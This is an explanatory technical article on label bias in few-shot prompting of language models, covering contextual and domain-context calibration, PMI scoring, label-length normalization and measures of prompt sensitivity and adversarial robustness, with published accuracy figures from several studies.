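# Calibrating few-shot prompts and measuring their robustness

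## How few-shot classification works and where label bias comes from

Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, uses a few worked examples in the prompt to get a language model to do a task. The model's weights do not change, so switching tasks requires changing only the prompt. One common use is text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, whether a post is hateful, or which topic an encyclopedia entry belongs to.

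A model that classifies this way often favours one label regardless of the input, a preference called label bias. Calibration here mainly means estimating that preference and removing it from the label probabilities. This can raise accuracy, and it is also relevant to robustness, meaning how much predictions change when someone rewords the prompt and how much an attacker can reduce accuracy. Both measurements start from the model's label probabilities, so any bias in those probabilities affects them too.

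### From a prompt to a prediction

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, illustrate sentiment classification with this prompt:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, that is, labelled examples. The third line holds the text to classify and breaks off where its label would stand. A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To get a classification out of this, the experimenter looks up the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" and takes the larger. These are the label words, each standing for one class. In the notation of Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, the prediction is

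$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{L}} P(y \mid x, C)$$

where $x$ is the input, $C$ is everything else in the prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of label words.

Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.12 and "Negative" 0.08, with the remaining 0.80 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. Rescaled to sum to one, the two become 0.60 and 0.40, and the prediction is Positive. With two labels the rule amounts to a threshold of 0.50 on the rescaled probability. It is often handier to work with the log-odds of the label words, which Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, call the separation:

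$$s(x) = \log \frac{P(\text{Positive} \mid x, C)}{P(\text{Negative} \mid x, C)}$$

The prediction is Positive when $s(x)$ is above zero. In the example it is $\log(0.60/0.40)$, or about 0.41.

The rule assumes that each label word is a single token, but GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "Negative" into "Neg" and "ative". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* by scoring the word with a space in front of it. When a label has to remain several tokens long, its length can itself cause bias, which *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats as a separate problem.

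An experimenter can vary several parts of the context $C$ independently. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, write $I$ for the instruction, $S$ for the demonstrations and $\sigma$ for their order. The instruction is a sentence stating the task; the prompt above has none. The fourth part is the format, the template that surrounds each text and label, here "Input: … Sentiment: …". Order matters because these models process text from left to right, so what comes first affects how they process everything after it.

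### How far accuracy moves with the prompt

None of these parts contains information about the review in the last line, but in 2021 two sensible prompts for the same task could give very different accuracy. Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, a balanced collection of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on every ordering of each set. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The effect also appeared with only two examples. A prompt with the negative review first scored 88.5%, and the same prompt with the positive review first scored 51.3%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced two-class test, so the bad orderings were barely better than that.

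These figures describe a small model from 2021 and should not be applied to current ones. Even then, a larger model did better and varied less on SST-2. With four demonstrations and no correction, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across five choices of demonstrations; the 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.1%, with a standard deviation of 10.2. But on CB, a textual entailment dataset with three classes, the large model's standard deviation was 19.4 points. Adding demonstrations did not reliably remove the variance, which remained high with 16.

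### Biases from the prompt and from the label words

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. Majority label bias is the model's tendency to repeat whichever label is most frequent among the demonstrations. When one class outnumbered the other in a four-example SST-2 prompt, the predictions of GPT-3 2.7B were heavily skewed toward that class, although the validation set was balanced. The extreme case is a prompt with one demonstration, where only one label appears. This helps explain why mean accuracy on DBPedia, a topic classification dataset with 14 classes, fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, as the model often repeated the label it had been shown. The model also repeated answers too often when the task was to recall a fact rather than choose a class. With four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four in the prompt, although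 the correct answer was among those four in only 24.7% of cases.

Recency bias is the tendency to repeat labels that appear near the end of the prompt. With two positive demonstrations followed by two negative ones, GPT-3 2.7B strongly favoured Negative. The bias could also outweigh the majority label, as when three positive demonstrations followed by one negative led to nearly 90% Negative predictions. In the fact-recall task, the model repeated the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth's 16.1 points too often. Recency bias is the natural explanation for the effect of reordering, since shuffling the demonstrations changes neither their content nor their balance.

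The remaining bias, which Zhao and colleagues call common token bias, is a tendency to predict label words that were common in the model's training text. DBPedia has the same number of entries in each class, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the label names, the correlation between a word's frequency on the web and the rate at which GPT-3 predicted its class was 0.67. They measured this with no demonstrations in the prompt, so neither the majority label nor the last label could have caused it.

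Later experiments qualify each of these accounts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested for majority label bias in a Llama-3.1-8B model that judged whether generated answers matched a reference, replying "Yes" or "No". The experiment kept the generated answers fixed and varied the labels of four demonstrations. With three "Yes" demonstrations out of four, the model accepted 86.0% of 200 answers from one video question-answering benchmark, compared with 56.5% for the human consensus. With three "No" demonstrations it accepted 58.0%, so the opposite imbalance had almost no effect. The pattern was the same on a second benchmark. The evidence is thin, because each imbalance was tested with only one set of demonstrations and the "Yes"-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an imbalance does equal harm in both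 directions.

Guo and Yuan's experiments are more relevant to the label words. They tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3, Qwen3.5 and three diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly filling in masked positions. With eight demonstrations alternating between positive and negative, four of the five models answered "positive" for 88% to 91% of a balanced set of film-review sentences. Neither majority nor recency bias can explain this, because the labels in the prompt were equally frequent and the last one was negative.

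Guo and Yuan then kept the same film reviews and changed only the label words. When "strong" stood for positive and "weak" for negative, all five models gave reasonably balanced predictions. When the words were "kind" and "cruel", four of the five answered "kind" at least 99% of the time. Word frequency was a poor predictor of which word a model would favour. In 14 of the cases of one-sided prediction, one label word was at least two and a half times as frequent as the other, and the model favoured the more frequent word in seven of them, no better than chance. The model's bias before it was given any demonstrations was a better predictor, matching the eventual direction in 33 of 45 cases. So there is good evidence that models favour some label words over others, but frequency in the training text is at best part of the reason.

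### Bias from the subject matter

The text to be classified can also bias a model toward one label, even when the text has no meaning. Fei and colleagues showed this with GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters, on a nearly balanced dataset of tweets labeled "hate" or "neutral". When they replaced the tweet with a string of random English words, the model gave the two labels about equal probability. When they drew the random words from the dataset's tweets, the probabilities became 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral", although such a string is ungrammatical and can mix words from both classes.

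They call this domain-label bias, and the explanation they offer is that a model picks up associations between words and labels during training. Medical notes are an intuitive example. Their ordinary vocabulary occurs more often in writing about sick people than about healthy ones, and so a model asked to choose between "sick" and "healthy" leans toward "sick" before it has taken in anything about the patient. To measure the bias for a given dataset, Fei and colleagues compare the two sets of label probabilities:

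$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \left| P(y \mid x_{\text{Eng}}) - P(y \mid x_{\text{dom}}) \right|$$

Here $x_{\text{Eng}}$ is a string of random English words and $x_{\text{dom}}$ is a string of random words from the dataset, both as long as an average input. The measure is zero when the source of the words makes no difference. In the tweet example, the measure would be 0.45 if the English words gave exactly even probabilities.

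On datasets where this measure was high, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing. Adding demonstrations did not help on three tweet datasets, where its average macro-F1 (a score that weights all classes equally) was 56.0 with no demonstrations, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. The bias was largest for detection tasks, such as identifying hate speech, and smallest for natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was relatively mild for film reviews, which make up SST-2, the dataset behind much of the evidence on label bias.

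Fei and colleagues fit the older findings into the same scheme. Their "vanilla-label bias" is the preference for certain label words without any context, and includes common token bias. Their "context-label bias" covers everything that comes from the prompt, including majority and recency effects. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) divides the three biases identified in 2021 the same way, but calls the two groups "model-intrinsic" and "contextual".

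### Why the biases act like a shifted threshold

Together, these biases tend to shift the model's probabilities toward a particular label. Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability of Positive that GPT-3 gave to 25 SST-2 sentences under one particular prompt. The probabilities separated positive from negative sentences fairly well, but they were too high overall, so the usual threshold of 0.50 classified many negative sentences as Positive. Raising the threshold to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy on the validation set.

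One can write this picture down by splitting the log-odds into two terms:

$$s(x) = e(x) + b(C)$$

The term $e(x)$ is the evidence that the input provides, and $b(C)$ is an offset that the prompt and label words add to every input. A threshold of 0.68 corresponds to log-odds of $\log(0.68/0.32)$, about 0.75, so $b$ was roughly 0.75 for that prompt. A mildly positive review with $e(x) = 0.5$ has log-odds of 1.25 under this prompt, and the model labels it Positive. Under another ordering with an offset of −0.75, the same review has log-odds of −0.25, and the model labels it Negative. If the offset is large enough, nearly every input gets the same label.

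Calibration procedures differ mainly in how they estimate the offset. Most estimate it from the label prior, the probability that a prompt gives each label before the input has any influence. Contextual calibration, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, estimates this prior from dummy inputs such as "N/A".

The threshold of 0.68 was the best available in hindsight, chosen using labelled data, so 94% is an upper limit for that prompt, and a practical method would probably fall short of it. Correcting a shift also doesn't always restore accuracy. Guo and Yuan examined 45 combinations of model and label words in which almost all predictions had gone to one side. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds for each combination rebalanced the predictions in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the log-odds held no usable information about the input once the offset was removed, so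 no choice of threshold could have restored accuracy.

### Two meanings of calibration

In most of machine learning, "calibration" means something else. A model is calibrated in the statistical sense when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, gives the example of a medical system that reports a 70% chance of disease: among patients who receive that figure, about 70% should turn out to have the disease. Formally,

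$$\Pr\big(Y = y_i \mid f(X) = p\big) = p_i$$

for every class $i$, where $f(X)$ is the vector of probabilities that the model returns. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. "Confidence calibration" is a clearer name for this property.

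In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues compare GPT-3 to a voltage meter or a weighing scale whose readings are off and that needs zeroing before use. They state that correcting the readings is a different goal from aligning confidence with accuracy. The two are still confused, partly because both are called "calibration" in the literature. Wang's survey, for example, is mostly about confidence but includes contextual calibration among its methods for language models.

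A model can have calibrated confidence without being free of label bias, and vice versa. If 80% of the reviews in a dataset are positive, a model that returns 0.80 for Positive on every review is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores the input. Conversely, a model that favours neither label may still assign 99% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time.

Temperature scaling, a standard method of confidence calibration, divides all the model's raw scores by one positive number. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme but keeps their ranking, so no predicted label changes. Any robustness measure computed from predicted labels on a fixed set of inputs and prompts also stays the same. Removing an offset, by contrast, can change predicted labels, so a paper that reports "calibrated" results should state which operation was used.

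### Measures of robustness

Prompt sensitivity, or the flip rate, is how often the predicted label for the same input changes when the prompt changes. Chen and colleagues define it for one input by comparing the original prediction with those under a set $\mathcal{P}$ of altered prompts:

$$\text{flip rate}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(I', S', \sigma') \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbf{1}\{ f(x, I, S, \sigma) \neq f(x, I', S', \sigma') \}$$

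The function $f$ returns the predicted label, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If two of five rewordings of the instruction change the label, the flip rate for that input is 0.4. A dataset's flip rate is the average over its inputs. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a model can have a flip rate of zero and still be wrong on every input.

The measures for adversarial attack do use the correct label. An adversary makes small changes meant to cause an error, such as swapping letters or replacing words. In few-shot prompting the changes may fall on the input or on the demonstrations; Wang and colleagues alter only the demonstrations. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out the standard definitions for image classifiers, and these carry over to text.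 Let $f(x_i)$ be the prediction for input $i$ before the attack, $f(x'_i)$ the prediction after it, $y_i$ the correct label, and $D$ the set of inputs, out of $N$, that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|D|}{N}$$

$$\text{attacked accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\{ f(x'_i) = y_i \}$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\{ f(x'_i) \neq y_i \}$$

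ASR stands for attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. Counting only these predictions keeps mistakes that the model was making anyway from passing as successes for the attacker, a reason also given in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021). The three quantities are tied together:

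$$\text{attacked accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

The identity holds when the adversary attacks only inputs in $D$. If it attacks every input and the experimenter counts all correct answers afterwards, the attack may accidentally correct some wrong predictions, which would make attacked accuracy higher than the identity implies.

Clean accuracy is worth reporting alongside either attack success rate (ASR) or attacked accuracy. A model with 80% clean accuracy and an ASR of 25% has an attacked accuracy of 60%. A model with 60% clean accuracy and the same ASR falls to 45%. The second model looks more robust by points lost (15 versus 20), less robust by attacked accuracy, and equally robust by ASR.

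A large offset can keep the predicted label the same when the prompt or the input changes, so a model that barely responds to its input can have a low flip rate and a low ASR. The offset also changes clean accuracy, which in turn changes the set $D$ on which the ASR depends and the baseline from which any loss of accuracy is measured.

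## Estimating the bias with content-free inputs

If the log-odds of the label words are the sum of evidence from the input and an offset from the prompt, an input with no evidence should leave only the offset. In content-free calibration, the experimenter therefore replaces the input with a dummy text, records the label probabilities, and uses them as the label prior. This requires no labelled data beyond the demonstrations.

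### Contextual calibration step by step

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with the two-example sentiment prompt, putting "N/A" in place of the review. A model with no label bias would give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. The full procedure for one prompt is as follows:

1. Put "N/A" in the slot for the input and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Record the probability of each label word and rescale these to sum to one.
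2. Repeat this with the word "MASK" in square brackets, and again with the empty string.
3. Average the three sets of probabilities. The result is the label prior, $\bar{P}_{\text{cf}}(y \mid C)$.
4. For each real input, divide the rescaled probability of each label by that label's prior.
5. Predict the label with the largest quotient.

In symbols, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\bar{P}_{\text{cf}}(y \mid C)}$$

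Suppose the averaged prior is 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative, and the model assigns a review a 55% probability of being Positive. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for Positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for Negative, so the prediction changes to Negative. A review at 70% has quotients of 1.13 and 0.79 and stays Positive. If $p$ is the model's probability for Positive, the calibrated prediction is Positive when $p/0.618 > (1-p)/0.382$, which simplifies to $p > 0.618$. The threshold therefore moves from 0.50 to the prior for Positive. Equivalently, the method subtracts $\log(0.618/0.382)$, about 0.48, from the log-odds of Positive for every input.

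Zhao and colleagues write the correction more generally as $W\hat{p} + b$, where $\hat{p}$ is the vector of label probabilities. Dividing by the prior means putting the reciprocals of the prior on the diagonal of $W$ and setting $b$ to zero. Subtracting the prior means setting $W$ to the identity and $b$ to minus the prior. The two methods give the same threshold when there are two labels, but can disagree when there are more. If the prior is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and an input scores (0.82, 0.13, 0.05), dividing gives the third label and subtracting gives the second. Zhao and colleagues found that division worked better for classification and subtraction for generating text, where the "labels" are the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary.

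Rescaling the quotients to sum to one gives corrected probabilities as well as labels. The published formula applies a softmax instead, which leaves the predicted label unchanged but narrows the range of probabilities. With the prior above, an input at 99% Positive before correction comes out at 83% after the softmax and 98% after rescaling.

Each prior applies to only one prompt. If the demonstrations, their order or the wording changes, the experimenter has to estimate the prior again, so a comparison of 20 prompts needs 20 priors. This adds little computation, because each prior takes three extra model calls however many inputs follow. The method also assumes that the model should assign equal probability to every label when the input contains no evidence. In a dataset where 80% of the reviews are positive, a bias toward Positive is partly justified, and removing it can lower accuracy.

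### Accuracy with a fixed prompt format

To test the method, Zhao and colleagues fixed one prompt format per dataset and drew five random sets of demonstrations, in arbitrary order and without balancing the labels. They ran each set with and without calibration, so both conditions used the same prompts. The results for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the six classification datasets, in percent accuracy, were:

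| Dataset | No demonstrations, uncalibrated | No demonstrations, calibrated | Four demonstrations, uncalibrated | Four demonstrations, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 43.9 | 73.9 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| TREC (6 question types) | 47.4 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 22.0 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| CB (3-way entailment) | 30.4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
| RTE (2-way entailment) | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
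| SST-2 (2-way sentiment) | 71.6 | 75.8 | 93.6 | 94.3 |

Calibration sometimes improves accuracy more than switching to a much larger model does. Without demonstrations, the calibrated 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 63.2% on AG News, 19.3 points above the uncalibrated 175-billion-parameter model. A comparison of two uncalibrated models can therefore reflect their label biases more than their ability to do the task.

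Calibration made little difference to the large model's accuracy on RTE and SST-2. With eight demonstrations, accuracy fell slightly, from 66.2% to 65.5% on RTE and from 95.6% to 95.3% on SST-2. SST-2 accuracy was already so high that there was little left to correct. On RTE, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a better threshold cannot add information that the model's probabilities lack.

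Contextual calibration can also lower accuracy substantially. Without demonstrations, it reduced the accuracy of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) on CB from 44.6% to 17.9%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing, and on DBPedia from 64.3% to 58.3%. With four demonstrations, calibration raised accuracy by 15 points on CB and 22 points on DBPedia.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their estimate with an "oracle", the diagonal $W$ that gave the highest accuracy on the labelled validation set. For the large GPT-3 on AG News, contextual calibration came close to the oracle. However, they had also chosen their three dummy inputs using AG News, so the gap may be wider on other datasets.

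### The choice of dummy input

The three dummy inputs are not the only reasonable ones. Zhao and colleagues tried several others, on SST-2 with one demonstration and on AG News with none:

| Dummy input | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncalibrated) | 48.5 | 66.5 |
| "N/A" | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| "MASK" in square brackets | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| Empty string | 64.7 | 72.9 |
| Average of these three | 66.5 | 79.0 |
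| Random keystrokes, first string | 64.5 | 79.3 |
| Random keystrokes, second string | 65.5 | 78.4 |
| "the man." | 62.0 | 79.4 |
| "the" | 59.0 | 69.1 |
| "abc" | 57.3 | 77.5 |

Every content-free input improved on the uncalibrated model, but accuracy varied by about 10 points on SST-2 and 9 on AG News depending on which one was used. Their ranking also differed between the datasets, as "abc" beat "N/A" on SST-2 but was the worst choice on AG News. Averaging several inputs is a sensible precaution, since the average of three inputs beat each one alone on both datasets. A published result should also state which content-free inputs the experimenter used.

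One reason for the spread is that a dummy input can favour a label. Fei and colleagues calibrated GPT-J with "N/A" on three sentiment datasets, after which its predictions leaned toward Positive. Repeating "N/A" to make a longer string made this worse, but using the same number of random English words did not. Since calibration divides by the prior, this lean suggests that the model treated "N/A" as somewhat negative and the correction overshot.

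### Random words from the task's own texts

Domain-context calibration, the method Fei and colleagues propose, replaces "N/A" with random words from the dataset. The experimenter pools the words of the unlabelled texts, draws as many as an average text contains, and puts the resulting string in the input slot. After $M$ draws, the prior is the average of the label probabilities:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid \text{random text}_j, C)$$

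As in contextual calibration, the method then divides each label's probability by its prior and picks the label with the largest quotient. The random strings have no grammar and mix words from all the classes, so they should not point to a particular label, but they keep the task's vocabulary. They can therefore capture domain-label bias, such as GPT-J's tendency to answer "hate" for almost any string of words from a set of tweets, which "N/A" cannot capture because it contains none of those words. Fei and colleagues got a stable estimate from 20 random strings and found that 50 unlabelled texts were enough to draw from.

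They tested the method with eight demonstrations and five random seeds, on 24 datasets for GPT-J and 12 of those for GPT-3. The scores are macro-F1. The means in the last row are calculated from the published scores for each dataset.

| Dataset | GPT-J, uncalibrated | GPT-J, contextual | GPT-J, domain-context | GPT-3, uncalibrated | GPT-3, contextual | GPT-3, domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
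| SST-2 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| AG News | 68.4 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 79.9 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| CB | 24.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 | 53.7 | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| Hate in tweets | 32.8 | 36.4 | 61.2 | 36.8 | 49.5 | 59.0 |
| Irony in tweets | 60.0 | 50.3 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 37.5 | 62.7 |
| Mean of all datasets | 48.9 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 64.3 |

Fei and colleagues give the average improvements as 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. These are relative gains, equal to about 10 and 8 percentage points. Contextual calibration does much worse here than in the original experiments, adding only one or two points on average and lowering GPT-J's score on 12 of the 24 datasets. Many of these datasets involve detecting hate speech or other offensive content, where domain-label bias is strongest. Domain-context calibration does not lower GPT-J's score on any dataset, and it lowers GPT-3's only on CB.

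The choice of method mattered even more without demonstrations. On three datasets for detecting hate, irony and offensive language in tweets, GPT-J averaged 56.0 uncalibrated, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 with domain-context calibration. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, did not remove the bias. An instruction-tuned GPT-3, given eight demonstrations and a task description, averaged 64.1 on the same datasets uncalibrated, 56.7 with contextual calibration and 68.1 with domain-context calibration.

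Fei and colleagues separately tested the changes that produced the improvement. Replacing "N/A" with one random English word helped, and so did using more words, up to the length of an average input. Taking the words from the dataset instead of from general English gave another large gain. On the hate-speech dataset, GPT-J still predicted "hate" too often after calibration with English words, however long the string.

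They also asked whether careful choice of label words could make calibration unnecessary. For hate speech, the labels "neutral" and "hate" caused severe domain-label bias, while the placeholders "X" and "Y" caused almost none and gave better results without calibration. But after domain-context calibration, "neutral" and "hate" did best. Meaningful label words help the model with the task, so choosing meaningless ones to avoid bias may reduce accuracy. This comparison covered only one model and one dataset.

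### Comparing each answer with its usual probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) arrived at a similar formula from a different problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice questions whose answers are phrases that change from question to question. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. A language model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which leaves little for the listed option "Whirlpool bath", although both answers are correct. A wrong option with more common wording can then get a higher probability than "Whirlpool bath".

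Their remedy, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the probability of each answer:

$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short phrase, usually the end of the prompt. When the prompt is "The bar closed because", the phrase is "because". For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it is "? the answer is:". Holtzman and colleagues first considered using the probability of an answer with no context at all, but those estimates varied widely. PMI scoring, like contextual calibration, divides by the probability of the answer without the input, but it leaves the input out instead of replacing it with a dummy text.

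The main experiments used no demonstrations and covered 16 test sets. With the largest GPT-3, PMI scoring raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. PMI scoring was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the test sets. Holtzman and colleagues also tried four demonstrations on two datasets, SST-2 and CommonsenseQA. PMI scoring was usually better there too, though uncorrected probabilities were better for two models on SST-2.

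The comparison with contextual calibration is harder to interpret. With the largest GPT-3, PMI scoring was more accurate on four of five classification datasets, by 0.8 to 6.5 points, and contextual calibration was 4.4 points better on SST-2. But Holtzman and colleagues took the contextual calibration figures from Zhao and colleagues' paper instead of running both methods on the same prompts. The largest GPT-3's uncorrected accuracy on AG News was 75.4% in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment and 43.9% in Zhao and colleagues', so the set-ups must have differed substantially. The uncorrected 75.4% was also higher than the accuracy with either PMI scoring (74.7%) or contextual calibration (73.9%).

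PMI scoring lowered accuracy where an answer's general plausibility was a useful clue. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the largest model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found that many correct answers were stock phrases, which are likely in almost any context, so dividing by their usual probability penalizes them. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a natural continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%. Many of the wrong continuations were on topic but oddly written, so how natural a continuation sounded by itself mattered more than how well it fit the passage.

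Competition between phrasings may also be only part of why PMI scoring helps. Holtzman and colleagues removed the competition on COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, by reversing each question so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each candidate answer. If competition were the whole problem, accuracy on the reversed questions should roughly match accuracy with PMI scoring on the original ones. It did for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 (76.8% and 77.0%). But the largest model scored 83.6% on the reversed questions, compared with 89.2% on the original ones with PMI scoring and 85.2% without correction. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed questions were less naturally phrased, which may explain some of the gap.

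### Labels with several tokens

The original contextual calibration uses only the first token of each label, so it cannot distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* proposes a version that scores the whole label. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it, an effect called label length bias. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted Yahoo questions by topic, it chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

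A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a label $y$ with $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, this is

$$P_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x, C) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, C, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \right)^{1/n}$$

Normalizing by length can create the opposite bias, in favor of longer labels. Suppose a two-token label has token probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98, and a competing one-token label has a probability of 0.10. The product for the longer label is about 0.02, so it scores below the shorter one. Its geometric mean is 0.14, so it scores higher after normalization, but only because the second token is almost certain once the first has appeared. In the Yahoo example, normalization made the model choose "Business & Finance" too often.

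Normalized contextual calibration therefore divides the geometric mean by its value for a content-free input $x_{\text{cf}}$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{P_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x, C)}{P_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x_{\text{cf}}, C)}$$

The probability of the almost certain second token now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. If the content-free input gives the long label's tokens probabilities of 0.01 and 0.98, and gives the short label 0.08, the quotients are 1.41 for the long label and 1.25 for the short one. The long label scores higher because the test input doubled the probability of its first token. In practice, the denominator is an average over five content-free inputs: the three that Zhao and colleagues used, a single space and "Lorem ipsum".

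The order of length normalization and calibration matters, as a test with a deliberately absurd label shows. Llama 3.1 8B was given a sentiment task with five ordinary labels and a sixth consisting of the opening lines of *A Tale of Two Cities*. For a "very positive" text, the raw probability was highest for "positive". With normalization alone, the Dickens passage ranked highest because it is easy to continue once begun. With calibration alone, the passage received 99%, because dividing by its tiny prior produced an enormous quotient. With both, "very positive" received 81%.

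The main experiment used five demonstrations, five random seeds and eight datasets with between 4 and 150 classes. For Llama 3.1 8B, mean macro-F1 was 54.2 with raw probabilities, 54.7 with length normalization alone and 63.5 with normalized contextual calibration. The correction also helped the 70-billion-parameter version, which improved from 56.5 to 64.5. The gains were greatest on datasets with many long labels. On Banking77, which sorts customer questions into 77 types, the smaller Llama improved from 37.8 to 59.5. But the correction lowered its score from 83.8 to 78.0 on AG News and from 42.3 to 38.2 on SST-5, a sentiment dataset with five classes. The paper's explanation is that five demonstrations already cover all the labels in these small label sets, so the correction helps little and adds error.

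In the same experiments, a baseline called "contextual calibration" averaged only 15.4 and scored almost zero on several datasets. This baseline extends the original method to whole labels without normalizing for length, which reproduces the failure in the Dickens example. Its low score is therefore not evidence against contextual calibration with single-token labels. Domain-context calibration fails in the same way on long labels, but with length normalization it reached 65.6 on Llama 3.1 8B, slightly above normalized contextual calibration.

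Normalized contextual calibration requires the probability of every token in every label. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, and some interfaces return them for only the 20 most likely tokens. An experimenter using such a model may be unable to apply the method, particularly with many classes.

### When "N/A" is not neutral

The main weakness of content-free calibration is in tasks that compare two texts. QNLI, for example, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Putting the obvious dummy input, "N/A", in both slots of the template makes the two texts identical. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that this led the model to favour "entailment", the label for a sentence that contains the answer. The estimated prior thus includes the model's judgement about the dummy texts as well as the bias of the prompt.

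A model with no label bias might still give the matching "N/A" pair 80% entailment. Calibration would then raise the threshold for entailment from 0.50 to 0.80. If the model gave a real entailing pair 75% entailment, the quotients would be 0.75/0.80 = 0.94 for entailment and 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 for non-entailment, so calibration would make a correct prediction wrong.

Zhou and colleagues ran both content-free methods with one demonstration and five choices of example on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, the smaller PaLM 2-S and the larger PaLM 2-L. Some of their accuracy figures were:

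| Dataset | PaLM 2-S, uncalibrated | PaLM 2-S, contextual | PaLM 2-S, domain-context | PaLM 2-L, uncalibrated | PaLM 2-L, contextual | PaLM 2-L, domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 81.20 | 56.86 | 65.62 | 64.68 | 69.71 | 68.97 |
| MNLI (3-way entailment) | 68.52 | 60.07 | 63.45 | 72.77 | 79.45 | 71.53 |
| CB | 45.71 | 29.64 | 65.71 | 92.86 | 85.72 | 92.86 |
| SST-2 | 93.62 | 95.50 | 94.29 | 93.16 | 95.82 | 94.91 |
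| Mean of 13 datasets | 66.20 | 62.39 | 64.98 | 75.16 | 77.83 | 76.89 |

On QNLI, contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 24 points, leaving it not far above chance. Calibrating with random words also lowered accuracy, even though two random strings do not match each other. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model picks up accidental relations between the random words and the demonstrations. On SST-2, which has only one text to classify, both methods improved both models' accuracy.

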